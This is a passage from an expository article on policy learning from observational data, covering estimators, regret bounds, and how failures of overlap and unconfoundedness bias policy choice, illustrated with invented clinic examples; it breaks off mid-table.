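# How failures of overlap and unconfoundedness undermine policy learning from observational data

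## Learning a policy from past records, and the two assumptions it needs

Policy learning is the branch of statistics and machine learning that uses records of past decisions and the outcomes that followed to choose a rule for future decisions. The rule uses what is known about a person to select an action, such as giving or withholding a drug, offering a place on a training course, or auditing their taxes. Economists, biostatisticians and computer scientists have all worked on the problem since the early 2000s, often under other names, such as treatment choice or offline contextual bandits.

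Take a clinic that has seen 1,000 patients with the same illness and wants a rule for who should get a certain drug. Its files hold each patient's severity on arrival, whether the doctor gave the drug, and whether the patient recovered. Suppose the totals are these (the numbers are invented):

| Group | Patients | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, drug | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| Severe, no drug | 100 | 30 (30%) |
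| Mild, drug | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Mild, no drug | 400 | 340 (85%) |

Among severe patients, recovery was 20 points higher with the drug, and among mild patients it was only 5 points lower. Yet overall, 56% of the patients who got the drug recovered, against 74% of those who did not, because the doctors gave it mostly to severe patients, who were less likely to recover anyway. Anyone who looked only at the overall figures would stop prescribing the drug.

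Zhou, Athey and Wager (2018), in *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning*, describe one of the field's basic difficulties. Sicker patients may be more likely to get the more aggressive treatment, and an analyst who does not account for that will misjudge every alternative rule. Often nobody wrote down how past decisions were made, so the analyst has to infer that from the data too. New experiments would avoid much of this difficulty, but they are not always possible. Changes to medical guidelines may need peer review, for instance, and regulators may have to approve a bank's new lending rules.

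### Potential outcomes, value and regret

Let X be a person's recorded characteristics, A the action taken and Y the outcome, with larger values of Y being better. The standard way to reason about actions not taken is to give each person a potential outcome Y(a) for each action a, meaning the outcome that person would have under that action. The recorded outcome is the one for the action taken, Y = Y(A), so the file of a patient who got the drug contains Y(drug) and can never contain Y(no drug). Writing outcomes this way assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on how the clinic treats others, which would be wrong for a vaccine.

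A policy π is a rule that maps characteristics to an action. Its value is the average outcome if everyone in the population were treated as the policy says:

V(π) = E[Y(π(X))]

The learner picks from a policy class Π, a set of permitted policies such as all decision trees of depth two. Law, ethics, budgets or the need for a rule that staff can follow may limit the class. Limits are also useful statistically, because if the policy may depend on a continuous characteristic in any way, the best rule can be so irregular that no finite sample guarantees getting close to it.

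Regret is the value of the best policy in the class minus the value of the policy chosen:

R(π̂) = V(π*) − V(π̂), where π* is the best policy in Π and π̂ the one chosen.

If the recovery rates within each severity group can be taken at face value, treating only the severe half of patients gives a value of 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 85% = 67.5%. Treating everyone gives 65%, and treating no one 57.5%. The clinic that stopped prescribing would therefore have a regret of 10 points. Regret compares a policy only with others in its class, so a rule can have zero regret and still be poor if the class is poor. In *Producing Policy Recommendations*, a review of the econometric literature, Opocher (2026) suggests asking whether the decision-maker would stay within the class even with unlimited resources. If not, regret within that class is the wrong measure.

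Two more terms describe where the records came from. The behaviour policy is the process, human or automatic, that chose the actions in them. The propensity is the probability that it takes action a for a person with characteristics x:

e(a | x) = P(A = a | X = x)

In the clinic, the propensity of the drug is 0.8 for severe patients and 0.2 for mild ones.

### The two assumptions

Everything above treated the recovery rates within each group as if they revealed what the drug does. Two assumptions justify that step.

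*Unconfoundedness* means that, among people with the same recorded characteristics X, the past action A was independent of the whole set of potential outcomes Y(a).

*Overlap.* The propensity e(a | x) is positive for every x in the population and every action a that some policy in the class might take there. Strict overlap requires e(a | x) ≥ κ for some fixed κ > 0.

Unconfoundedness fails if the doctors' decisions depended on a hidden confounder, something that also affected recovery but is missing from the files. Overlap fails if they never gave the drug to some kind of patient whom a candidate policy would treat. A randomised trial satisfies both assumptions by design, but ordinary records may satisfy neither. An analyst can look for failures of overlap because it concerns only the actions and characteristics in the files, but failures of unconfoundedness are harder to detect because it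 concerns outcomes that nobody observed.

Under the two assumptions together, the records determine a policy's value, even though that value depends on unseen outcomes. For a fixed policy π, let a denote π(x), the action it takes at x. For simplicity, we assume that X has finitely many values.

(1) V(π) = Σₓ P(X = x) · E[Y(a) | X = x]

(2) V(π) = Σₓ P(X = x) · E[Y(a) | A = a, X = x]

(3) V(π) = Σₓ P(X = x) · E[Y | A = a, X = x]

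Line 1 only splits the average by type of person. Line 2 uses both assumptions. Unconfoundedness allows the extra condition A = a because, among people with the same x, those who received action a are then no different from those who did not. Overlap ensures that such people exist; without it, the conditional average is undefined. Line 3 replaces the potential outcome with the recorded one, since the two are equal for anyone who received a. Everything in line 3 is observable, so the clinic can compute it with enough files.

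The same quantity has a second form. The average outcome among people who received a equals the average of 1{A = a} · Y over everyone with characteristics x, divided by the share who received a. (The symbol 1{...} is 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.) Substituting this into line 3 gives

(4) V(π) = E[ 1{A = π(X)} · Y / e(A | X) ]

Here the need for overlap is plain, because the propensity is in the denominator.

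Policy learning also implicitly requires that the people the policy will govern resemble the people in the records. The basic theory assumes that the two populations are identical.

### Three ways to estimate a value

Lines 3 and 4 each lead to an estimator, and a third estimator combines them. *Optimal Policy Learning with Observational Data in Multi-Action Scenarios* (Cerulli, 2024) describes all three. Let μ̂(a, x) be a model's predicted outcome under action a, let ê(a | x) be the estimated propensity, and let i index the n records.

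The regression estimator predicts the outcome of the policy's action for everyone and averages the predictions:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ μ̂(π(Xᵢ), Xᵢ)

The estimate is consistent (it approaches the true value as records accumulate) if the outcome model is right, but it can be badly off if the model has the wrong form.

Inverse propensity weighting (IPW) needs no outcome model. It keeps the records that agree with the policy and weights each by one over its propensity:

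V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1{Aᵢ = π(Xᵢ)} · Yᵢ / ê(Aᵢ | Xᵢ)

To estimate recoveries under the policy of treating everyone, IPW counts each of the clinic's 200 recoveries among treated severe patients 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, and each of the 80 among treated mild patients 1/0.2 = 5 times. The total is 250 + 400 = 650 recoveries per 1,000 patients, which matches the 65% found above. Each treated mild patient stands in for four who went untreated, so a few unusual recoveries in that small group would change the estimate substantially. IPW is unbiased when the propensities are known and positive, but gives wrong estimates when the propensity model is wrong.

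The doubly robust estimator starts from the regression prediction and corrects it with the weighted prediction errors of the records that agree with the policy:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ ( μ̂(π(Xᵢ), Xᵢ) + 1{Aᵢ = π(Xᵢ)} · (Yᵢ − μ̂(Aᵢ, Xᵢ)) / ê(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) )

It is consistent if either model is right, and a short calculation shows why. Let μ and e stand for the true functions and hold the two fitted models fixed. At characteristics x, with a = π(x), the expected term in the sum is μ̂ + (e/ê)(μ − μ̂). Subtracting the truth μ leaves

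(μ̂ − μ) · (ê − e) / ê

The error is the product of the two models' errors, so it is zero when either model is correct and very small when both are slightly wrong. The guarantees below depend heavily on this property.

The estimator is robust to mistakes in modelling the records, but not to hidden confounders. Both models use only recorded characteristics, and the calculation takes μ to be the mean potential outcome, which line 2 equates with a recorded average under the two assumptions. Where an action has no records, there are also no prediction errors with which to correct the regression.

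### Choosing a policy, and what the theory guarantees

Learning now becomes a search: compute V̂(π) for the policies in the class and take the one with the highest estimate,

π̂ = the policy in Π that maximises V̂(π)

Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Who Should Be Treated?*, call this empirical welfare maximisation and use the IPW estimate as the objective. The more familiar method is to fit a regression for each action and treat everyone whose predicted benefit is positive. The two methods can produce different policies even when both policies have the same form, as an example in the working-paper version (Kitagawa and Tetenov, 2017) shows. The example uses data on 11,204 adults from a randomised study of a US job training programme, where two thirds of participants were offered services. The policies could depend on years of education and earnings in the previous year. The outcome was earnings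 over the next 30 months, less $774 for each person assigned to the programme.

Treating everyone had an estimated gain of $385 per person over treating no one. The rule obtained by fitting linear regressions treated 96% of people, with an estimated gain of $466. The linear rule that maximised estimated welfare directly treated 90%, with an estimated gain of $712. The regression rule favoured people with higher past earnings, while the welfare-maximising rule favoured people with lower past earnings. A misspecified regression can lead to the wrong linear rule however large the sample, because it is fitted to predict outcomes rather than to choose whom to treat. The 95% interval for the $712 gain runs from −$107 to $1,532, so even with this many randomised records, the welfare-maximising rule may be no better than treating no one.

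What can theory promise in general? Kitagawa and Tetenov assume unconfoundedness, strict overlap, known propensities and bounded outcomes, and prove that the expected regret is at most

C · (M/κ) · √(v/n)

for every population that meets these conditions. Here n is the number of records. M is the length of an interval that contains all possible outcomes (1 for the clinic, where a patient recovers or does not). With two actions, κ is the strict-overlap constant: all propensities lie between κ and 1 − κ. C is a universal constant, the same for every problem. The remaining symbol, v, is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the policy class, a measure of its flexibility. It is the largest number of distinct people for whom the class contains a policy producing every possible pattern of treated and untreated. Linear rules in two characteristics have v = 3. Three people who do not lie on a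 line can be split in all eight ways, while no set of four can be split in all sixteen.

Under this formula, halving the bound takes four times as many records. If κ falls tenfold, say from 0.2 to 0.02, restoring the same bound takes a hundred times as many. As κ goes to zero, the bound goes to infinity and no longer guarantees anything.

Kitagawa and Tetenov also prove a lower bound on regret. When n is at least 16v, for any method there is an admissible population on which its expected regret is at least about 0.03 · M · √(v/n). No algorithm can therefore improve on the √(v/n) rate for all admissible populations. The lower bound does not contain κ, so the two results together establish how worst-case regret depends on sample size and flexibility, but not exactly how much thin overlap increases it. Faster rates are possible under more favorable conditions, for example when the class contains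 the ideal rule and few people have treatment effects near zero.

As Opocher stresses, the guarantee is an average over all the samples that might have been drawn. It applies to the learning procedure, not to the particular policy learned from one clinic's files.

Propensities are rarely known outside experiments. If the analyst uses estimated propensities in IPW, the bound on regret shrinks only as fast as those estimates improve, and flexible estimates improve slowly. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the errors in all the estimated models shrink at the rate n^(−1/4), where n is the number of records. The available regret bound for IPW then shrinks at that rate too, while the doubly robust method keeps the √(1/n) rate. With 10,000 records, ignoring constants, the bound is 0.1 for IPW and 0.01 for the doubly robust method.

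*Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Athey and Wager, 2021) established the result for two actions. Its procedure uses cross-fitting, which splits the records into several parts and scores each part with models fitted on the others, so that no record's own outcome enters the predictions made for it. The procedure then chooses the policy with the highest doubly robust estimate. The draft of that article, *Efficient Policy Learning* (Athey and Wager, 2018), gives a bound on expected regret of order √(v · S/n), up to a logarithmic factor. Here S is a variance that reflects the noise in estimating the best policy's gain from the records, and it is larger when propensities are small.

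Zhou and colleagues extended the approach to any finite number of actions and gave search methods that find the exact best decision tree. Their central condition, which follows from the product formula above, is that the mean squared error of the outcome model times that of the propensity model must shrink faster than 1/n. This means a good model of one can make up for a mediocre model of the other.

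The doubly robust bound is more general, but it holds only above some sample size, whereas Kitagawa and Tetenov's bound for known propensities holds at every sample size. That threshold depends on features of the population that a clinic cannot determine from its records. The doubly robust approach also still requires both overlap and unconfoundedness. Propensities estimated from recorded characteristics can replace knowledge of the behaviour policy only if those characteristics are enough to explain it.

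Even when both assumptions hold, there may be too few records to learn the best policy. Bastani, Bastani and Chen (2026) note in *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* that this is common in practice. They distinguish finding the best policy from two easier tasks: finding a policy that beats giving everyone the same action, and establishing only that such a policy exists. Finding the best policy is strictly harder than finding an improvement because it requires the right decision even for people whom the treatment barely affects. Those decisions take many records to get right, even though they have little effect on outcomes.

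### Sampling error and bias

The regret bounds rest on a simple inequality, which also shows what happens when an assumption fails. Let V̄(π) be the number that the estimate V̂(π) approaches as the records grow without limit. If the assumptions hold and the models are right, V̄(π) equals the true value V(π). In general there is a gap,

b(π) = V̄(π) − V(π)

which is the bias that remains with unlimited data. Substituting V = V̄ − b into the definition of regret gives

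V(π*) − V(π̂) = V̄(π*) − V̄(π̂) + b(π̂) − b(π*)

Now add and subtract the estimates for the two policies:

V̄(π*) − V̄(π̂) = ( V̄(π*) − V̂(π*) ) + ( V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂) ) + ( V̂(π̂) − V̄(π̂) )

The middle bracket is zero or negative, since π̂ has the highest estimate in the class. Each outer bracket is at most the largest sampling error, meaning the largest distance between V̂ and V̄ over all policies in the class. Hence

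**regret ≤ 2 × (largest sampling error) + b(π̂) − b(π*)**

When b is zero, this is the inequality Kitagawa and Tetenov start from, and they get their √(v/n) term by bounding the sampling error. More records shrink that error but don't change b.

Bias affects the choice of policy only when it differs between policies. An estimator that overstates every policy's value by ten points still ranks the policies correctly, because b(π̂) and b(π*) cancel. An estimator that overstates some policies but not others can rank them incorrectly, and maximisation makes this worse because it favours policies with high estimates, including those that are high only because of bias. With unlimited data, the chosen policy is the one with the largest V + b, which need not have a large V.

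Failures of the two assumptions affect different terms of the inequality. Propensities that are positive but small increase the sampling error, which more data can in principle reduce. If a propensity is exactly zero, there are no records for part of some policies' value, so whatever the estimator substitutes for that part contributes to b. A hidden confounder invalidates line 2 of the derivation, and the resulting gap between recorded averages and mean potential outcomes also contributes to b.

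The clinic example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose an analyst ignores severity and compares only two policies, treating everyone and treating no one. The estimates are the raw recovery rates, 56% and 74%, but the true values calculated earlier are 65% and 57.5%. The bias b is therefore −9 points for treating everyone and +16.5 points for treating no one, and the analyst chooses to treat no one. Without sampling error, the inequality allows a regret of up to 25.5 points, and the actual regret is 7.5 points. More files in the same proportions would lead to the same choice and the same regret.

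## Checking whether the records cover the actions a policy would take

Many analysts skip the overlap check, although it needs no outcome data. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a review of 79 studies, found that 54 of them (68%) never mentioned overlap, which medical researchers usually call positivity. Only 20 (25%) reported checking it.

The check has five steps:

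1. List the actions that laws, guidelines or business rules ruled out for some people.
2. Estimate the propensities from the recorded characteristics.
3. Inspect the distribution of the propensities for each action.
4. Compute the effective sample size of each candidate policy.
5. Describe the people for whom a policy would take an action that the records don't cover.

### Coverage depends on the policy

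A policy's value involves only the outcomes of the actions it would take, so only those actions need a positive propensity. Oberst, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies*, define the set of people for whom the records cover a policy π as

C(π) = { x : e(a | x) > ε for every action a that π might take at x }

where ε is a small threshold that the analyst sets. Estimating the average effect of a drug requires both treated and untreated patients of every kind. Estimating the value of a policy that withholds the drug from mild patients requires no treated mild patients at all. The same records can therefore support one policy and not another.

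The overlap assumption requires the records to cover the actions of every policy in the class. The check must also use all the characteristics that unconfoundedness requires, even if the policy uses only a few of them. If doctors never gave the drug to patients with kidney failure, a decision tree that splits only on age and severity would still assign it to some of those patients, and the records contain no outcomes for such patients on the drug.

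### Gaps made by rules and gaps made by chance

A structural overlap failure occurs when some kind of person could not have received an action, so its propensity for them is exactly zero. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* gives two examples from stroke care. Current guidelines rule out clot-dissolving drugs for patients who arrive more than 24 hours after the stroke, and surgical clot removal for patients without a blockage in a large vessel. In a practical overlap failure, the action was possible, but few or no such people in the sample happened to receive it.

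Data alone may not distinguish the two. Take 1,000 patients, half of them mild cases, and suppose that doctors gave the drug to mild patients with a propensity of 0.001. The expected number of treated mild patients is 500 × 0.001 = 0.5, and the chance of seeing none is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

If a clinic gives the drug to 0.1% of mild patients, a sample of 500 will most likely include no treated patients, just as it would if a guideline had forbidden the drug. By the usual 95% standard, seeing no treated patients among 500 is compatible with any propensity from zero to about 0.6%. At a propensity of 0.1%, the clinic would need about 3,000 mild patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one treated.

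Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) point out in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* that only knowledge of how people made the decisions can settle whether a gap is structural or practical. The procedure therefore starts with a list of rules rather than a model. More records of the same kind can fill a practical gap but not a structural one. If the guideline will also bind the new policy, the analyst can remove the forbidden actions from the policy class, and the gap no longer matters. But the analyst can't use these records to find out whether the guideline is a good one.

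### Looking at the propensities

The next step is to fit a model that predicts the action from the recorded characteristics. Analysts commonly plot the estimated propensities for people who did and did not receive an action, and look for ranges where one group is missing. For policy learning, the plot should show each person's propensity for the action the policy would choose for them, whether or not they received it. In the example above, suppose that severe patients had a propensity of 0.8 and that no mild patient received the drug. A plot of treated patients alone would show 0.8 for all of them and leave out the half of the 1,000 patients whose propensities are near zero.

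A moderate propensity isn't always evidence of coverage either. A logistic regression fitted to patients under 80 might estimate a propensity of 0.4 for a 95-year-old, even though the records contain nobody that old. Oberst and colleagues therefore count a person as covered only if they lie within the bulk of the recorded population and have large enough propensities.

Continuous actions, such as doses, are harder to check because exact doses seldom repeat. The analyst has to estimate a density, and the result depends on how they estimate it. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues* (Ring and Schomaker, 2025) proposes a measure of how well the data support the chosen estimate for each observation, partly so that researchers can detect problems without first fitting a model.

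### Effective sample size

Let wᵢ be the weight that IPW gives to record i:

wᵢ = 1{Aᵢ = π(Xᵢ)} / ê(Aᵢ | Xᵢ)

For a policy that randomises, the numerator is the probability that the policy takes the recorded action. The effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

The formula comes from comparing variances. If every outcome has variance σ², an ordinary average of n outcomes has variance σ²/n. A weighted average, ΣwᵢYᵢ/Σwᵢ, has variance σ² · Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)², which equals σ²/n_eff. *Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks* (2018) notes that survey statisticians have used the same idea, under the name "design effect", since at least the 1960s.

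In the original clinic, doctors gave the drug to 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. The 1,000 files are worth very different amounts for the four possible policies:

| Policy | Records that agree with it | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Treat only severe patients | 800 | 800 |
| Treat everyone | 500 | 320 |
| Treat no one | 500 | 320 |
| Treat only mild patients | 200 | 200 |

The closer a policy is to what the doctors already did, the more the records reveal about it.

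A complete gap in the records can make the effective sample size misleadingly large. Suppose a policy would treat everyone in the clinic where mild patients had a propensity of 0.001. If no mild patient received the drug, the 400 treated severe patients all have weight 1.25, and the effective sample size is 400. If one mild patient did receive it, that patient has a weight of 1,000, and the effective sample size drops to about 2. The second sample contains more information, but the first has a larger effective sample size because its untreated mild patients get no weight. The average weight over all records helps to detect the gap. It should be close to 1 when the records fully cover the policy's actions, but it is 0.5 in the first sample because no mild patients, who make up half the population, were treated. A policy that treated only severe patients in this clinic would have an effective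 sample size of nearly 900 and an average weight of 1.

Effective sample sizes from real medical records can be very small. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, learned a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received exactly the treatments the policy recommended. Even for a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action, the number was 167. These are counts of patients with non-zero weight, so the formula above would give the same numbers or lower ones. Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, report that 500 test records had an effective sample size of 500 for the clinicians' behaviour but 1.9 for a policy built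 on a language model, with one patient carrying two thirds of the total weight. The policies in both studies make a series of decisions for each patient, which shrinks the effective sample size much faster than a single decision does.

Analysts can also check which patients get the most weight in an estimate. Gottesman and colleagues found that, under one estimator, never treating anyone seemed to be the best policy. The only patients whose records matched that policy were those whom doctors had left untreated, and they were at low risk to begin with.

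A large sample does not guarantee coverage. In *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance*, Bulbulia, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied whether attending services improves well-being. They used a New Zealand survey with 38,477 people who did not attend at the start. Only 2–3% of them began attending in any year, so the data could not support a policy under which everyone attends. A policy under which all attenders stop passed the researchers' checks, because people stopped attending more often than they started. Among policies that only change probabilities, one that divided each non-attender's probability of staying away by five passed, but one that divided it by ten did not.

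The difference between those last two policies is small. The first raises a 3% chance of starting to about 81%, and the second raises it to about 90%. If everyone had that 3% chance, the effective sample size for a single year would be 4.6% of the records under the first policy, 3.7% under the second, and 3% if everyone were made to attend. Support varies by degree, so any line between "supported" and "unsupported" policies is a judgement.

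### Describing the people outside the covered set

A clinic that has to decide which patients a policy may govern needs a description of the patients with extreme propensities, such as "patients over 75 with kidney disease". A list of those patients is of little use. Rules often create the gaps in the records, so short rules can often describe them. *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing* (2021) uses this argument to justify fitting decision trees to the uncovered areas.

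Oberst and colleagues' algorithm, OverRule, describes which people the records cover. It first finds a short logical rule for a compact region that contains most of the recorded population and leaves out distant outliers. It then fits a propensity model within that region and uses it to label each person as covered or not. The analyst can have these labels reflect coverage for a particular policy. A second short rule then reproduces the labels as well as possible. Shorter rules are easier to understand but misclassify more people.

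Chatton and colleagues use Positivity Regression Trees (PoRT), which need no propensity model. The algorithm fits small decision trees that predict the action, first from each characteristic alone, then from each pair, and so on up to a chosen limit. It reports every group that makes up at least a share α of the sample and in which the share of people who received the action is below β. Later rounds leave out characteristics that already account for a gap, which keeps the descriptions of the groups short.

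The method can also report gaps that are due to chance. Chatton and colleagues tried it on a survey of 6,224 students, 1,175 of whom had experienced violence in childhood. Among those 1,175, the algorithm reported thirteen groups in which high religious involvement was too rare to study, with the threshold β set at 2.1%. In one group of 57, only one student (2%) had high involvement, and one more would have lifted the group well above the threshold. Another group had 12 students, none with high involvement. If the true rate in such a group were 10%, a sample of 12 would still contain none 28% of the time, and an algorithm that searches many groups will find some such samples. Chatton and colleagues judged that the gap in the group of 57 was probably due to chance, since nothing about parents' education makes high religious involvement impossible.

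### Why more covariates make overlap harder

Researchers are usually advised to record and adjust for as many characteristics (covariates) as possible to make unconfoundedness plausible. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that adjusting for more covariates makes strict overlap much harder to satisfy.

Consider two actions, with half the population treated, and suppose that every propensity lies between κ and 1 − κ. Let p be the number of covariates and Δₖ the difference between the treated and untreated means of covariate k. Then

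(1/p) Σₖ |Δₖ| ≤ √(λB/p), where B = 1/(κ(1 − κ)) − 4

Here λ measures how strongly the covariates vary together. Each group's covariance matrix has a largest eigenvalue, and λ is the smaller of the two. For uncorrelated covariates with variance 1, λ is 1 however many there are. The right-hand side then goes to zero as p grows, so the two groups must become almost identical on the average covariate. With κ = 0.1, the average difference can be at most 0.84 standard deviations for 10 covariates, 0.27 for 100, and 0.08 for 1,000.

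The proof is short. Let r(x) be the density of x among treated people divided by its density among untreated people. With half the population treated, Bayes' theorem gives r(x) = e(x)/(1 − e(x)), where e(x) is the propensity of treatment. Strict overlap therefore keeps r between κ/(1 − κ) and (1 − κ)/κ. Among the untreated, r has an average of 1, and a variable with that average and that range has a variance of at most B. Now take any weighted sum of the covariates. The difference between its treated and untreated means equals its covariance with r among the untreated, which is at most its standard deviation times √B. Choosing the weights in proportion to the Δₖ gives

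Σₖ Δₖ² ≤ λB

If λ stays constant, the total on the left has a fixed limit that all p covariates must share.

Small differences between treated and untreated people add up. Suppose that each of 100 yes/no characteristics is "yes" for 60% of treated people and 40% of untreated people, and that they are independent within each group. Each "yes" multiplies the odds of treatment by 1.5, and each "no" divides them by 1.5. A typical treated person has 60 "yes" and 40 "no" answers, so their odds of treatment are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. Together the characteristics nearly determine who got the treatment, even though each is only weakly related to it. The inequality is also a lenient test. In this example it rules out κ = 0.1 only when there are at least 43 characteristics, although with just six, anyone who has all six "yes" answers already has a propensity above 0.9.

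This result concerns the population, so a larger sample doesn't help. A practical test follows from a bound that D'Amour and colleagues prove. The share of people with propensities between κ and 1 − κ is at most (1 − accuracy)/κ, where accuracy is that of the best possible classifier of who received the treatment. If a model predicts treatment correctly for 99% of new records, at most 10% of people can have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9. For the rest, the records mostly cover only the action they were likely to receive. With many covariates, the records can therefore support only policies close to existing practice.

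Strict overlap can hold with many covariates in two situations. The covariates may be so strongly correlated that λ grows in proportion to p, meaning they mostly measure the same few things, or past decisions may have depended on only a few of them. But an analyst who relies on the second possibility has to assume that those few are also enough for unconfoundedness, and the long list of covariates was supposed to make that assumption unnecessary. An analyst can safely leave out a variable that influenced the treatment but affects the outcome only through the treatment, because adjusting for it makes overlap worse and removes no confounding.

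### When the estimated propensities are wrong

Propensity estimates can be extreme even when overlap holds. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, simulated treatments that depended on a single hidden variable, with good overlap by construction. The analyst saw only a large number of sparse stand-ins for that variable, like the words in a doctor's notes. Many estimated propensities fell below 0.03 or above 0.97, and the share grew with the number of stand-ins. D'Amour and colleagues' results imply that these extremes must be estimation errors. When treatment depends on the covariates only through a hidden variable, the true propensity given the covariates is an average of the propensities given that variable, so it must lie within their range.

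Zhang and Cai found a similar pattern in the records of intensive-care patients treated with intravenous fluid for sepsis. When they estimated propensities from 40 structured variables, such as age and laboratory results, 8% fell outside the same limits. The share was 26% when they used only doctors' notes and 24% when they used both. As a remedy, they trained a model to select a small set of relevant words. The share then fell to zero, and the effective sample size rose from 22% of the records to 83%.

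That evidence is weaker than it looks. Nobody knows the true propensities for these patients, and some of the extreme ones may have been right, since notes often record why a doctor chose a treatment. The analysis without notes also used a simpler model, which may explain part of the difference. Above all, a model that ignored every covariate would give everyone the same propensity and also put none outside the limits. In Zhang and Cai's simulations, where they knew the true effect, a rival method put 1.5% of propensities outside the limits, compared with 10.7% for their method, but the rival's IPW estimates had a larger average error (0.94 compared with 0.70). When confounding information was spread over the whole document, selecting words gave more biased estimates than using all of them.

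A crude propensity model can hide real gaps in the same way. In the clinic where no mild patient received the drug, an analyst who left out severity would estimate a propensity of 0.4 for everyone. The policy of treating everyone would have an effective sample size of 400 and an average weight of 1, and would pass every numerical check described above. A logistic regression without interactions can miss a gap even when the data include all the relevant variables, for example if a guideline excluded only older patients with kidney disease from treatment.

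Testing the model on records that were not used to fit it helps detect both false gaps and missed ones. If the model gives some patients a 1% chance of receiving the drug, but 15% of such patients in the new records received it, the gap is spurious. If it gives a known subgroup a 40% chance and nobody in that subgroup received the drug, the model is too crude to show the gap. Comparing several models also helps, because a gap that appears under only one of them is suspect.

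The thresholds that analysts apply to all these numbers have little justification. Chatton and colleagues set β by a formula from the literature, 5/(√n · ln n), which gives 2.3% for 1,000 records and 0.04% for a million. Lowering the threshold as the sample grows is sensible, since a propensity of 0.1% means hundreds of treated patients in a large enough database. But the formula was originally designed to decide where to cap extreme weights, not whether the records cover a policy.

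Another common rule requires an effective sample size of at least 10% of the records. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) applies it to a policy for stroke patients, which had 94 effective records out of 44,894, or 0.2%. But precision depends on the effective sample size itself, not its share of the records. If about half the patients recovered, 94 effective records would give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points by the formula above. A study of 200 patients that just met the 10% rule would have 20 effective records and a margin of about 22 points.

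## How missing overlap biases value estimates and selects the wrong policy

When the records contain no outcomes for an action, the standard estimators still produce a value for every policy that would take it. They differ in what they substitute for the missing outcomes, and a bad substitute can reverse the ranking of the policies.

Take another clinic, where half the patients are mild cases and half are severe. The outcome is now death, so lower is better. The doctors never gave the drug to mild patients and gave it to severe patients half the time. The true figures (again invented) are these:

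| Group | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug | Propensity of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 30% | 0 |
| Severe | 60% | 40% | 0.5 |

The clinic can learn three of the four death rates from its records, but not the 30% rate for treated mild patients, however many files it collects. Under the best policy, which treats only severe patients, 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30% of patients die. If the clinic treated everyone, 35% would die. Unconfoundedness holds here, so missing overlap is the only problem.

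### IPW counts the missing outcomes as zero

As before, μ(a, x) is the mean potential outcome of action a at characteristics x. Let U(π) be the set of characteristics for which the policy π takes an action with zero propensity. Outside U(π), the IPW average converges to the right contribution, P(X = x) · μ(π(x), x). Inside U(π), no record ever agrees with the policy, so the indicator 1{A = π(X)} is always zero and these people contribute nothing. With unlimited data the estimate therefore approaches

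V̄(π) = sum over x outside U(π) of P(X = x) · μ(π(x), x)

Subtracting the true value, which sums over all x, leaves the bias:

**b(π) = − sum over x in U(π) of P(X = x) · μ(π(x), x)**

The bias equals minus the expected outcome on the unsupported actions. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove the same result for policies that randomise. For treating everyone in the clinic, the bias in the death rate is −0.5 × 30% = −15 points. With unlimited data, the four possible policies compare as follows:

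| Policy | True deaths | IPW estimate of deaths | True survival | IPW estimate of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat only severe patients | 30% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Treat everyone | 35% | 20% | 65% | 30% |
| Treat no one | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Treat only mild patients | 45% | 30% | 55% | 20% |

An analyst who minimises estimated deaths would choose to treat everyone, which has a regret of 5 points. IPW also gives the worst policy, treating only mild patients, the same estimate as the best one.

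If the analyst recodes the outcome as survival, the same method on the same data avoids the unsupported action. IPW gives the missing patients an outcome of zero, which counts them all as survivors when the outcome is death and as deaths when the outcome is survival. In general, adding a constant c to every outcome leaves the true ranking unchanged but shifts the bias by −c times the share of people in U(π).

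The survival coding leads to the right policy here only by luck. Suppose the drug cut deaths among mild patients to 10%. Treating everyone would then be the best policy, with 25% deaths. But the records would be the same, so IPW on survival would still not select it.

Sachdeva and colleagues observed the effect of outcome coding in experiments with an image-classification dataset and a credit-card dataset. They simulated past decisions and set every propensity below 0.01 to zero. The policies learned with IPW got worse as more actions lost support. Shifting the outcomes from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of −1 to 0, like counting deaths instead of survivals, made IPW perform much worse. This optimistic coding is also more dangerous in practice because, as Sachdeva and colleagues note, people who run a system tend to avoid actions they expect to go badly, so many of the unrecorded actions really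 are bad.

They also prove how large the regret can be. Let D be the largest share of people for whom a policy in the class would take an unsupported action. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and the class includes the behaviour policy, there is a population in which IPW can select a policy with a regret of at least D, even with unlimited data. The proof supposes that every recorded action leads to an outcome of 0 and every unrecorded one to an outcome of 1. All the estimates are then zero, so IPW may return current practice. In the clinic example, D is one half. With survival coded as 1, the worst case is that every patient in the files died, while the drug would have saved every mild patient.

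### Regression extrapolates

The regression estimator needs a prediction for mild patients on the drug, and it has to get one from a model fitted to other patients. Three ordinary models fit all three recorded death rates exactly but disagree about the fourth:

| Assumption in the outcome model | Predicted deaths, mild with drug | Estimated deaths, treating everyone |
|---|---|---|
| The drug changes everyone's risk by the same number of points | 0% | 20% |
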